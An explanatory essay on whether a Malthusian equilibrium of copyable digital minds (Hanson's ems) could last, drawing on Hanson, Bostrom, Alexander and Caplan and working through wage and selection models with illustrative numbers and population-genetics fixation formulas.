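# Whether a Malthusian equilibrium of digital minds could last, and what unlimited time implies

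## What a Malthusian equilibrium of digital minds is

A Malthusian equilibrium is a state in which a population has grown until its typical member earns just enough to survive, and to which the population returns after a disturbance. It is named after Thomas Malthus (1766–1834), an English political economist who thought that the labouring poor lived in roughly this state. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, so anyone with the right access can copy, pause or edit it. Since the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson and others have argued that digital minds, if they could copy themselves cheaply and compete freely for work, would multiply until each earned only what it costs to run. This state might last for millions of years, or forever. Or selection (the change in a population when heritable types multiply at different rates) might keep altering the minds until little remained of what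 people value about minds.

### Malthus's mechanism

Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that an unchecked population doubles at a regular interval, which he put at twenty-five years based on evidence from the United States. He thought the food supply could grow by at most a constant amount in each interval. He assumed Britain had seven million people and enough food for them. After fifty years of unchecked growth, there would be twenty-eight million people and food for twenty-one million. Something has to keep the population within the limits of the food supply, and much of his explanation depends on wages.

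Malthus argued that when labourers earn more than they need, they marry earlier and raise more children. More labourers then compete for the same work, so wages fall while food prices rise. Income sinks back to subsistence, couples put off marriage, and the population stops growing. Cheap labour then leads farmers to hire more workers and cultivate new land, which makes labourers comfortable again and restarts the cycle. His equilibrium is therefore a level around which income swings. It is a little above the level at which people starve, since he thought that many people hold back from marrying merely for fear of losing rank.

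Human populations can grow too slowly to keep up with the economy. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) points out that a couple can produce about one child a year, that the child needs about 15 years to mature, and that people in rich countries want far fewer children than they could support. When the economy grows faster than the population, average income rises, as it has for two centuries. Bostrom sees this as a temporary disequilibrium, not a refutation of Malthus.

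### The same mechanism for minds that copy

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes software that reproduces the workings of one particular human brain. Hanson and Bostrom called this an upload, and Hanson later coined the shorter word "em". Nobody has made one. In Hanson's example, an em who works as a contract lawyer is deciding whether to copy herself. She makes the copy if she thinks it would find life worth living on the wage it could expect, and she can borrow the money to do so if that wage covers the repayments. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work without delay. Each new copy lowers the wage of contract lawyers a little, and copying continues until the wage nears the lowest that any one capable em will accept.

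Bostrom thinks a population of digital minds could double in days or less. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, lists a "compute overhang" as one driver of rapid growth: whoever can run the first digital mind will probably own enough computers to run many.

An em's subsistence costs are mainly hardware rent, plus energy and cooling. Hanson sets the subsistence level at the point where a further cut in living standards would lower the em's output so much that it could no longer afford even the reduced life. Subsistence therefore also includes rest, but only if the rest raises the em's output enough to pay for itself.

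An example with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit. Suppose that 1,000 ems do a certain kind of legal work, each earning $100,000 a year and costing $10,000 a year to run. To find out how fast the wage falls as copies arrive, one needs a rule. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the textbook one, in which a competitive market pays each worker what one more worker would add to output:

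$$w = a A L^{a-1} K^{b}$$

Here $w$ is the wage, $L$ the number of workers, $K$ the stock of capital (buildings, machines), $A$ the level of technology, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers between 0 and 1. Since $a-1$ is negative, extra workers lower the wage if nothing else changes. If $a$ and $b are both one half and technology and capital stay fixed, four times as many workers halve the wage, and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth.

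So copying starts when the wage is $100,000 and ends when it reaches $10,000, at which point there are 100,000 ems. If their number doubles daily, this takes about a week. At Malthus's rate of one doubling every twenty-five years, it would take about 166 years, long enough for an economy to grow a great deal. If the running cost then halves to $5,000, every em briefly has $5,000 to spare. The spare money pays for copies, and two days later there are 400,000 ems earning $5,000 each. If the running cost rises instead, ems that cannot pay it stop running, and the wage of the rest rises until it covers the new cost.

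Wages can keep falling even if most ems refuse to make low-paid copies. Suppose nearly all the lawyers refuse to make a copy that would earn under $30,000, so copying pauses at about 11,000 workers. A single em who is content with $10,000 can still keep copying herself, until her copies fill the market and the others are priced out. Hanson calls these two stopping points "values limits" and "subsistence limits", and he expects the first to give way to the second because copying favors whoever will work for least.

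This result requires that enough ems be willing to copy themselves, that they not form a cartel to keep wages up, and that some input stay scarce. Barnett notes that if labour and capital grow in step and nothing else limits production, the wage need not fall. It falls when production depends on something that investment cannot expand, such as land or energy, and technology improves too slowly to compensate. He thinks wages could hold up or even rise for many years after machines can do all human work, but not indefinitely. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers likewise raise human wages at first, while they complement human workers, and lower them later, once they mostly replace those workers.

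The example also assumes that ems can rent any amount of hardware at a fixed price. In practice, hardware would limit how many could run at once. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) illustrates this limit by division. If digital minds had $10^{24}$ operations per second to run on and each needed $10^{13}$, then $10^{11}$ of them (a hundred billion) could run at once. Even with such a limit, the ems would earn only enough to cover their hardware. If the lawyers above could find hardware for only 50,000, their wage would stop falling at about $14,000, but they would bid against one another for the machines until the rent was $14,000 too. The difference between the wage and the original rent would go to whoever owned the hardware.

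### Hanson's em economy

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society based on this mechanism. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2016, calls the Malthusian model "the eye of the storm" and quotes the book's central claim that wages fall to near the full cost of the hardware that runs an em. Scarce talent earns almost no premium, because anyone can have as many copies of the best lawyer as of the worst. Employers would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today, since a lawyer would no longer cost more than a janitor.

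In a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes most ems as copies of the "best few hundred humans", typically running at 1,000 times human speed. Many last only the few hours they need to do one task. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger, observes in his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* that a virtual world can supply mansions and banquets for almost nothing, so ems on a subsistence wage mainly lack leisure.

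Hanson expects this era to last one or two calendar years, which minds running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as one or two thousand years. After that, he says, "something else may happen, I know not what." He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his starting assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent regardless.

### Low wages and low incomes

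A wage is what someone earns by working. Income also includes rent, dividends, gifts and welfare payments, and the mechanism described so far doesn't force those down. If we add to the invented example 1,000 people who own all the capital and do no work, they receive half of the economy's output when the exponents are one half.

| Stage | Running cost of an em | Number of ems | Wage of an em | Income of an owner |
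|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | $10,000 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Wage meets cost | $10,000 | 100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| After cost halves and copying resumes | $5,000 | 400,000 | $5,000 | $2,000,000 |

The ems' wage falls to a twentieth of its old level, and the owners grow twenty times richer. Hanson drew this conclusion in 1994, arguing that ordinary people who held shares in the right firms could stop working and still get richer, while those who had only their labour would need help, for instance from a tax on ems. Barnett's version is worse for people without capital, because wages can fall as low as the cost of running a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a human.

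A few very rich owners can raise the mean income far above the median, so it matters which of the two a forecast is about. In the second row of the table, the median income is $10,000 and the mean is nearly $20,000. Hanson wrote that his claims are mostly about the median, because theory predicts medians more clearly than means. He was commenting in the discussion under *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a post by Wei Dai that collects ways the future might avoid subsistence incomes.

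Subsistence wages lead to subsistence incomes only if those with income to spare spend it on more copies. Only some would, but they would multiply, and their descendants would split the inherited wealth. Bostrom similarly argues that a state that promised every em a minimum income and let ems copy freely would go bankrupt very quickly, however fast its economy grew. A rich minority that chooses not to copy itself can coexist with a Malthusian majority for as long as its property rights hold.

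### Two meanings of "stable"

Someone who calls such an equilibrium stable may mean that income stays at subsistence or that the minds stay as they are. Either can easily be true without the other.

A reader's comment under *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to the review, describes a case in which someone edits an em so that it does the same work on 10 per cent less processing power. In the invented economy, this em costs $9,000 to run, while the others cost $10,000. Its owner can profitably make copies until the wage falls to $9,000, at which point none of the original ems can pay their rent. Workers earn subsistence wages before and after, so incomes alone don't show that every worker in the industry has been replaced by a different kind of worker. The same thing can happen again with the next edit. Whether that is a loss depends on what the edits remove. Bostrom worries about an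 endpoint at which nobody is conscious, and Alexander worries about ems stripped down into something inhuman.

A population can therefore stay poor forever while its members change completely. A government strong enough to ration copying might instead keep both the minds and their comfortable income unchanged for a very long time.

Hanson's defence of ems concerns the second meaning. He argues that people who take breaks, let their minds wander and fall in love are often productive partly because of these habits, so competition would repair and reuse most of human psychology before discarding any of it. He adds that he is not "trying to offer any long term assurances".

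### Three horizons

The length of the long term makes a large difference. The shortest horizon is the em era, which lasts a year or two by the calendar but millennia as ems experience it.

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson makes a separate argument that covers millions to trillions of years and doesn't depend on ems. If income doubled only once a century, a million years would multiply it by about $10^{3000}$, and our galaxy has only some $10^{70}$ atoms. Income growth must therefore slow. The population of any group that keeps reproducing freely will then grow faster than income, and most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence unless strong central control prevents this. Settling other galaxies would not change the outcome. As Bostrom notes, even if we expanded at the speed of light, resources would grow only as a power of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

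Human history is a poor guide to how quickly digital minds would reach such limits. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, argues that world population rose more or less continuously from the beginning of farming until industry changed the basis of production. For humanity as a whole, it argues, the Malthusian long run was so long that it "almost doesn't matter". A population of digital minds that doubled in a day would reach its limits sooner.

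Infinite time is different from any finite time, however long. If an event has the same tiny chance of happening in every century, it may well not happen in a trillion years, but in infinite time it happens with probability one. Some of the strongest claims about what selection must eventually do to minds depend on infinite time, but Hanson's and Bostrom's arguments do not.

One view of these longer horizons is that under perfect competition (an idealised market with many rivals, free entry and no power over prices), every trait that brings even a small advantage eventually spreads, so the minds will keep changing until they have no trait that uses more resources than it brings in. The opposing view is that we can learn very little from such long-range arguments, because they depend on conditions that nobody can observe and leave out possibilities that nobody has thought of.

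Wei Dai leans towards the second, and advises anyone who thinks a far-future outcome is inevitable to ask repeatedly what they might have overlooked. A commenter under his post called Hanson's very long view "essentially non-empirical". A reply objected that income per head had barely grown over a million years of human existence, as Malthus's theory predicts, and asked which other theory did better.

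## The argument that every advantageous trait eventually spreads

The view that competition will remove every disadvantageous trait from digital minds rests on the following argument from natural selection.

1. New variants of digital minds keep arising.
2. Copies inherit the traits of the mind they come from.
3. For any trait that costs more than it earns, some variant without that trait can do the same work for less, or more work for the same money.
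4. Nothing shields the costlier minds. No law, private fortune or agreement among competitors lets them go on paying for the trait.
5. Time is unlimited.

Therefore every trait that lowers fitness (the rate at which a type of mind increases its numbers or resources relative to others) eventually disappears. Lacking such a trait is an advantage, so this is the same claim as "every advantageous trait eventually spreads".

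The conclusion follows from the premises almost by arithmetic, because whatever keeps growing faster eventually makes up nearly all of the total. The five premises are empirical, and any of them could be false in the world that digital minds will live in. Assuming perfect competition makes the fourth true by definition, but then someone has to show that a real economy would stay close enough to perfect competition for long enough.

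Bostrom thinks random copying errors could become negligible, because a digital mind can check each copy against the original before running it. New variants would still come from learning, from combining parts of different minds and from deliberate edits. The commenter under *Alexander on Age of Em* who imagined the em with a 10 per cent saving in processing power added that people would keep making such edits because they could license them. If the licence costs 5 per cent of wages, an edited em earning $10,000 pays $9,000 for hardware and $500 for its licence, and has $500 left to spend on copies. Copying continues until the wage falls to about $9,470, which is too little to support an unedited em. In the invented market for em lawyers, the researchers who made the edit would then collect more than $50 million a year until somebody found a better one. The commenter expects many people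 to go into this line of research.

Among humans, the process often fails because children don't reliably inherit their parents' preferences. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) discusses the Quiverfull movement, whose members believe that God wants them to have as many children as possible. They calculate that a group making up 2 per cent of the population would grow to half of it within three generations if its couples had eight children each and all other couples had two. But they also admit that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If that holds for their own children, only 1.6 of each couple's eight stay, fewer than the two needed to replace their parents, so the movement shrinks. A copied mind starts with all of its original's preferences, so copying avoids this initial loss, though the copy may change later.

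The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose a trait adds $b$ to a mind's yearly earnings and $c$ to its yearly costs. Given the other premises, the trait will eventually disappear if $c$ exceeds $b$ by any amount. The argument provides no way to find $b$ and $c$ for traits such as friendship or curiosity. Someone could accept every step and still expect digital minds to stay largely human, if most human traits earn at least as much as they cost. The argument also requires that a mind can work without the trait. If two traits are so entangled that removing either one alone would wreck the mind, only their combined earnings and costs matter.

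Bostrom wrote the fullest version of the pessimistic case, but he says we have no strong reason for or against assuming that the traits we value will turn out unfit. He argues against the "Panglossian" view that evolution has produced ever better things so far and will probably continue to. He thinks the record proves little, partly because only planets where evolution succeeded have observers. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it started, observers on the remaining 0.1 per cent would still see an encouraging history.

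### Minds that outsource themselves, and minds that only work

Bostrom gives two scenarios. In one, "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people become ems and copy themselves many times. Neuroscience then advances far enough for engineers to divide a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules built to a common standard are compatible with more of the others, so they earn more, and the standard spreads. An em then has no reason to keep its own arithmetic module running when it can rent one whenever it does its accounts, and the same is true of language. Finally, it hands over decisions about its own life to an executive module that scans its goals and manages its assets accordingly. Ems may keep these abilities for themselves, but those that do pay more for the same result and lose out over time.

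At the end of this process the economy consists of things that may be much simpler than a human mind (single modules), much larger (colonies of modules), or about as complex but built quite differently. Bostrom doesn't claim to derive whether any of them is conscious, but argues by comparison. Most people assume that a corporation feels nothing beyond what its employees feel, and that removing an epileptic piece of brain doesn't harm that piece. If the things that win out are like either of these, the society would be rich, ingenious and, in his word, "uninhabited".

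The scenario depends heavily on minds being cleanly separable into modules, and Bostrom concedes that they might not be. A mathematics module may have to fit its language module so closely that the cheapest package is roughly a whole human mind. Economists have long asked a similar question about why firms employ people when they could buy every service on the market. The classic answer, from Ronald Coase, is that finding suppliers and bargaining with them also costs money. Bostrom points to that literature without reviewing it. How much a mind would outsource presumably depends on what transactions between modules would cost, and nobody has an estimate.

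His other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", needs no assumption about consciousness. The minds still feel things but no longer do anything for its own sake. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing and friendship because a taste for them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, fitness might instead come from endless drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

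Bostrom cites sperm banks as evidence that people don't always want what would maximise their reproductive fitness. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much sperm as he could, but few men do. Selection has not yet adapted human desires to sperm banks or contraceptives. If technology and society stayed as they are now, he argues, people would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control, unless a culture that favoured large families spread first. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, average nine children per woman.

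### Whether play could survive as a signal

Some habits that look useless persist because selection favors them, not because it has yet to remove them. People already danced and joked in the Pleistocene, and other animals put on displays too. Biologists explain many such habits as hard-to-fake signals. A peacock with an enormous tail shows peahens that he is fit enough to carry it, and people who joke or dance well may likewise be showing that they have healthy brains. Playful minds might therefore keep an advantage in a digital economy, because they could use play to demonstrate qualities that others care about.

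Bostrom can't rule this out, but he has three doubts. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying don't need mates. Second, digital minds may have more efficient ways of proving their worth. A bank checking whether a borrower is solvent looks at his statements and title deeds, not his watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need its poems as evidence. Third, the signals that survive might not be worth having. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest competed for rank by publicly destroying their own wealth, and a gang member may use violence for a similar purpose.

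The doubt about inspection looks strongest for copied minds, since an employer who has tested one copy knows a good deal about all the others. But it undermines only one reason for play, its value as a signal. A joke that keeps a team working together is worth the time it takes even if it signals nothing.

### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that keep consciousness and do some things for their own sake. He distinguishes two ways these agents could lose to fitter rivals. The rivals might gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, so that the agents die out. Or the agents might live on, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and of all wealth falls towards zero.

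The second outcome can look almost good under some hypothetical growth rates. Suppose the two kinds of agent start out equally numerous, and eudaemonic agents increase by 1 per cent a year while their rivals increase by 2 per cent. After a thousand years there are about 21,000 times as many eudaemonic agents as at the start, but they make up only about one in 19,000 of the population.

For the argument in premises to show that the trait disappears, the trait's falling share must turn into falling numbers. That happens when resources run short and the majority can seize what the minority holds, or outbid it. Otherwise a disadvantageous trait can persist in a small part of the world, just as a rich minority that doesn't copy itself can. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property in the long run. Even if they could, he would count the outcome as a disaster, because the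 fitter agents would reach unclaimed space, sunlight and matter first and use them for nothing of value. Whether that is a disaster depends on what one cares about. Someone who mainly wants large numbers of good lives to exist might be fairly content with the thousand years described above.

### Alexander's four restraints

Alexander extends the argument from minds to competition of every kind. When competitors are all trying to maximise one thing and find they can get more of it by giving up something else they value, whoever does so first pulls ahead. The others soon follow, which returns everyone to the same relative position but without the thing they gave up. He calls this process Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice, and takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

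His purest example is an island of rats that live comfortably and make art until there are as many rats as the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food. In each generation its members die at a slightly lower rate than the other rats, and after a while no rat makes art. Any sect that tries to revive art dies out within a few generations.

Why is there still so much art in the human world? Alexander names four restraints, and expects technology to weaken them all.

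A surplus sometimes reduces competition for a while. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it feed without serious competition until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks humanity has a similar surplus now, and that the ability to create new agents quickly would use it up. Physical limits also restrain exploitation. A slave owner who allowed his slaves no food or sleep would soon get less work out of them, so cruelty becomes unprofitable at some point. Drugs can push that point further out, and robots that need neither food nor sleep remove the limit.

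The need to please people also restrains competition. An Ethiopian coffee plantation can't let quality slip too far, or Americans will stop buying, and it can't treat workers too badly, or they will leave. That protection lasts only while the plantation needs human pickers and customers. The remaining restraint is coordination. People use governments, guilds and customs to punish those who would gain by giving up something that everyone values. Alexander grants that the internet makes coordination easier, but he worries about systems that nobody can regulate even in principle, and about a superintelligence more powerful than everyone else combined.

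These restraints affect different premises. Surplus and coordination protect minds that have a disadvantageous trait. Physical limits and choosy customers keep the trait from being a disadvantage in the first place, since exhausted workers and bad coffee bring in less money. Alexander therefore has to be right in four separate forecasts, one for the failure of each restraint. If even one restraint held, it would preserve some values, though perhaps not many.

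### From ems with leisure to an economy with no one in it

Two years later, in *Book Review*, Alexander applied this thinking to Hanson's ems. He placed them on a line from the present world to what he called the Ascended Economy, an idea he took from the writer Nick Land, though he was not sure he had read Land correctly. Ems with leisure come early on the line, followed by ems without leisure and then ems with altered minds.

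Hanson himself thinks ems might accept changes that suppress sexual desire. Alexander expects these within about ten minutes of the first em, because a high enough dose of an ordinary antidepressant can already have that effect. He also suggests that employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to selected parts of an em's brain, so that its attention never drifts, and take control of its reward centre to make it enjoy whatever they wanted done. Researchers could test each change on thousands of identical copies and reload any that broke. An em with all these changes would think only about its task and would not want to think about anything else. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such ems and a world with nobody in it.

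He illustrates the extreme case with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm and its chief executive with business software, each time because the replacement is more profitable. Banks that lend in order to grow replace its shareholders. Its customers are now other companies that need batteries for their lorries. Mining, trade and perhaps space travel continue, but no one benefits from them.

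The profit motive explains why the company would replace its staff but not why its shareholders would disappear, since owners don't get richer by removing themselves. For that step, Alexander's argument depends on selection among owners. Companies that reinvest everything have to outgrow those that spend some of their profits on their owners, and the law has to let companies with no human owner hold property. Both could happen, but the second is a fairly visible political decision.

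### Hanson's defence of breaks, daydreams and friends

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson defends human habits by pointing to how people work today. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People whose minds wander neglect the task at hand but come across problems and opportunities that nobody had noticed. Workers who concentrate on the immediate job often lose out to colleagues who tend their social ties and play office politics, and love and sex help people form and keep such ties. Because these habits arose by helping our ancestors compete, he expects repairing them to make more sense than starting from scratch. His example of a productive mind is Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job. Hanson thinks many copies of him, more or less as he is, would be in demand in an em economy.

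Breaks are a good test of this because Hanson has put numbers on their effect. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, he estimates that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent for each minute of rest. If those rates simply add up, an em that works eight hours without a pause finishes at 52 per cent of its best and averages 76 per cent. An em that rests for six minutes after every hour of work produces about 88 per cent of what it would if it worked nonstop at its best. So, as Hanson says, employers would lose by abolishing breaks.

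But Alexander takes an easier method from the same book, which is to let one em rest properly, copy it in that state, run the copy until it tires, then delete it and start a fresh one. If each copy runs for an hour, it averages 97 per cent and never takes a break. In another version, one em spends every day on holiday while a thousand copies of it work, so 99.9 per cent of the workforce is always working. The method suits jobs that carry nothing over from one day to the next, such as surgery, better than long projects. Where it works, ems still need rest but spend almost no time resting.

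Hanson has shown that some human traits may earn more than they cost, which is enough to refute the assumption that competition favours a thoughtless drudge. He hasn't shown that all of them do. He makes the claim only for the early em era, and he bases it on habits that helped our ancestors, whereas Bostrom worries that the setting will change. Some of these habits may also help the worker more than the firm. Skill at office politics gets people promoted, but a company staffed by copies of one person might gain by editing it out. A long series of such edits, each of them profitable, can produce a mind very different from the original.

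Alexander's argument also has a gap, because he offers no evidence that a mind that can't wander does better work over a month or a year. Hanson doubts that Alexander himself would get much more done on drugs that kept him on task. The effect probably differs between jobs, and employers with thousands of identical copies of a mind could measure it by experiment.

### Selection for docility

Selection could also transform the population through the choice of whom to copy, without anyone editing a mind. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that Bryan Caplan asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have little private life and never complain. Hanson thought that docility mattered little to most of his book, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan judged them 80 per cent wrong,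 according to *Caplan Debate Status*, another post there. Hanson put the figure at 63 per cent, and attributed half of the errors to Caplan's belief that ems would be literally robot-like.

Caplan (2016) argues that a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves with little human personality. He expects that most people won't see ems as human, so the law won't treat them as human. Humans will at first decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in, and they will be able to choose slavery. Morality and law aside, he says, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that the owner doesn't know what they are capable of, and this matters even less if he can pick docile people to copy. With copies, the owner can find out by running a few dozen under threat of death, seeing what they achieve, and then torturing any other copy that achieves less. Caplan doesn't expect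 this treatment to soften later, because kindness gets more expensive as the em economy grows and ems "bred for docility" are unlikely to rebel. In another post on Econlib (2016), he predicts that people will treat ems worse than animals, more like characters in a video game. This doesn't trouble him, since he doesn't believe that ems would be conscious.

In a reply Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), Hanson says that most people in history were not slaves, even under strong competition, and that the slaves of Stalin and Hitler were not known for their output. Caplan agrees that their productivity was normally low, but considers the Soviet Union's captive nuclear scientists a powerful counterexample. Hanson then researched the subject for *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias. Buyers in the American South paid more for men, for artisan skills, and for a guarantee that the slave was healthy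 and would not run away. He found no data on docility. Psychologists class docility as part of passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism, agreeableness and a lack of openness. Of these, only agreeableness suggests better work in most jobs today.

The evidence is thin on both sides. Caplan cited nothing specific for his claims about personality. Hanson's correlations come from people who can resign. They also describe averages, while an em employer would look for the one person in a million who is both docile and brilliant.

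The history of slavery suggests that much depends on supervision. Alexander reports an argument by the historian John Moes that ancient masters often paid their slaves, or let them buy their freedom, because they couldn't tell whether someone doing skilled work was slacking. Caplan thinks copying solves that problem. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, replies that it does so only if tasks are uniform and stay uniform. A human who checks on an ordinary em once a day leaves it alone for three or four years of its own time, about as long as the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. (The owner could employ other ems as overseers, but then somebody has to watch them.)

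A reader on Overcoming Bias argues that docile ems would not outcompete defiant ones by asking for less pay, because every em has to accept the market rate or cease to exist. At subsistence wages, a docile em and a defiant one therefore cost the same. Docility would need some other advantage, perhaps making supervision cheaper.

### How selfish the competitors have to be

The blog Nintil answers *Meditations on Moloch* almost line by line, and suggests that most of Alexander's pessimism would disappear if he assumed people were 95 per cent selfish instead of 100. One of Alexander's examples can be used to test this. A lake has 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution losses. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers use one, they earn $700 each, and a farmer who then switches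 his off earns $999.

He gains $299 by switching off the filter and costs the others a total of $999. One way to read "95 per cent selfish" is that he counts someone else's dollar as worth five cents of his own money. Their loss then counts as about $50 to him, so he switches the filter off. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents each to leave it running.

Nintil's better argument is that people usually deal with one another more than once. Cheats get a reputation, partners punish them, and cooperating becomes more advantageous than cheating. Alexander's rats could agree to limit what they eat and punish any rat that broke the agreement. Or they could divide the island into plots on which some families chose to stay small, provided that the others respected the boundaries. Selection would preserve niceness that raises fitness in this way, but it would work against unselfishness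 that brings no benefit in return. A population that starts out 95 per cent selfish will therefore become more selfish if completely selfish variants arise and nothing holds them back.

Nintil also objects that perfect competition doesn't exist. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com competed until both were exhausted, then merged in 2000. Workers form unions and producers form cartels. On this view, firms have to give up every value except profit only because perfect competition is defined that way, which tells us little about real firms. That is a fair objection to arguing from today's markets, but cheap copying of digital minds would weaken it. Nintil points out that a company which demands very long hours eventually runs out of people who want to work there, and must then offer better conditions or stop growing. A company that employs ems would need to find only one such person, because it could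 then make copies.

Nintil argues that markets also differ from evolution because people can look ahead. They can notice an approaching meteorite and act, for example, which evolution cannot do. Foresight might likewise let digital minds see that they were about to lose something they valued and agree to prevent it. But foresight could also hasten the loss. Bostrom points out that powers which expect more single-minded rivals to overtake them may cut back on everything they do for its own sake while they are still ahead, choosing to give up what selection might have taken a very long time to remove.

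## Mathematical models of how an advantage spreads

The claim that every advantageous trait eventually spreads does not specify how long this takes. Biologists have been calculating such times for genes since the 1920s, and economists later made similar calculations for money. Their models can be used to work out how long an advantage of a given size takes to spread and when it fails to spread at all, but not which traits of a digital mind would be advantageous.

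### How fast a steady advantage spreads

Suppose that minds of a new type leave on average $1+s$ copies in each generation for every copy that minds of the old type leave. The number $s$ is the new type's advantage. If $R_0$ is the ratio of new minds to old ones at the start, the ratio after $t$ generations is

$$R_t = (1+s)^t R_0$$

The size of the population doesn't appear in this formula. In a Malthusian equilibrium the total stays constant, so the old type has to shrink as the new one grows, but the ratio changes exactly as it would in an expanding population.

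For the new type to go from one in a million to half of the population, its ratio to the rest must rise from about one millionth to one. This takes $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)/\ln(1+s)$ generations, or about $13.8/s$ when $s$ is small. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, that is about 13,800 generations, or 38 years if a generation lasts a day. After 19 years, the new type is still only one in a thousand. *Puzzles in modern biology. II. Language, cancer and the recursive processes* describes such repeated multiplication as turning "constancy of benefit into explosive increase".

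| Advantage per generation | Generations from one in a million to half | Time at one generation a day | Chance that a single new variant survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 145 days | 18% |
| 1% | 1,390 | 3.8 years | 2% |
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 38 years | 0.2% |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 million | 37,800 years | 0.0002% |

(The last column comes from a formula explained below.)

With one generation a day, an advantage of 0.1 per cent only doubles the ratio of new minds to old over two years, about the length of Hanson's em era. A type needs an advantage of about 1.9 per cent to grow from one in a million minds to half of them in that time. Small inefficiencies in human psychology could therefore easily outlast the em era, but a million years of the same competition would eliminate them.

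A generation might also be much longer than a day, because the speed of selection in an em economy would depend on credit as well as on how long it takes to copy a file. The edited em that costs $9,000 a year to run when the wage is $10,000 has a yearly surplus of $1,000. If it can pay for copies only out of that surplus, its line grows by about 11 per cent a year and takes about 130 years to go from one in a million to half the population. If banks lend freely against the future earnings of copies, the same edit can spread as fast as anyone can find hardware.

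The formula also assumes that the advantage stays the same. Suppose a trait alternates between a gain of 10 per cent in one generation and a loss of 10 per cent in the next. Its average advantage is zero, but $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, so the ratio of minds with the trait to those without it falls by 1 per cent every two generations. A tiny advantage spreads over millions of generations only if changes in technology and prices don't reverse it.

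### Why most new variants die out

Even a useful variant starts as a single mind, which someone may switch off before it leaves any copies. As *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* explains, what happens to a variant depends largely on chance while it is rare, and its growth becomes nearly predictable only once it is common.

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the line of descent from one new mind never dies out. Suppose the number of copies each mind leaves follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for a count of many independent, unlikely events) with mean $1+s$. The line dies out only if the line of every one of those copies dies out, which gives

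$$1-\pi = e^{-(1+s)\pi}$$

Taking logarithms of both sides and ignoring the smallest terms gives $\pi + \pi^2/2 \approx (1+s)\pi$, so $\pi \approx 2s$. This is Haldane's formula, named after the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. A variant with an advantage of 0.1 per cent has one chance in 500 of surviving, so it has to arise about 500 times on average before it takes hold. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested the formula by simulation. Each run put one new variant into a population of 250,000 and followed it until it died out or took over, with 200,000 runs for each value of $s$. The results matched $2s$ when the advantage was small and fell below it as the advantage grew.

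An advantage is less likely to spread if some minds leave far more copies than others. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the chance more generally as $2s/\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is the variance in the number of offspring. The variance is about one in the Poisson case, but it could be 100 or more in an em economy where employers copy a few stars thousands of times and almost never copy anyone else. With a variance of 100, a slightly better em would have a hundredth of the chance it has in the Poisson case.

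In small populations, luck can even spread harmful variants. The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the probability of fixation, which *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* writes out in full. For a single new variant among $N$ minds that copy themselves whole, it becomes

$$\frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

When $N$ is large and $s$ positive, this is again about $2s$. Selection has little effect on differences much smaller than $1/N$. With only 100 minds, a variant with an advantage of 0.1 per cent reaches fixation 1.1 per cent of the time, while one with no effect does so 1 per cent of the time. In a population of 1,000, a variant that is 0.1 per cent worse than the rest still takes over about a third as often as one with no effect.

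The relevant $N$ is the number of minds that might have descendants, which could be far below the number running. If a firm sends a thousand copies of one em to work each morning and deletes them at night, only the original counts toward $N$. An economy with a hundred billion running minds might have an $N$ of a few hundred.

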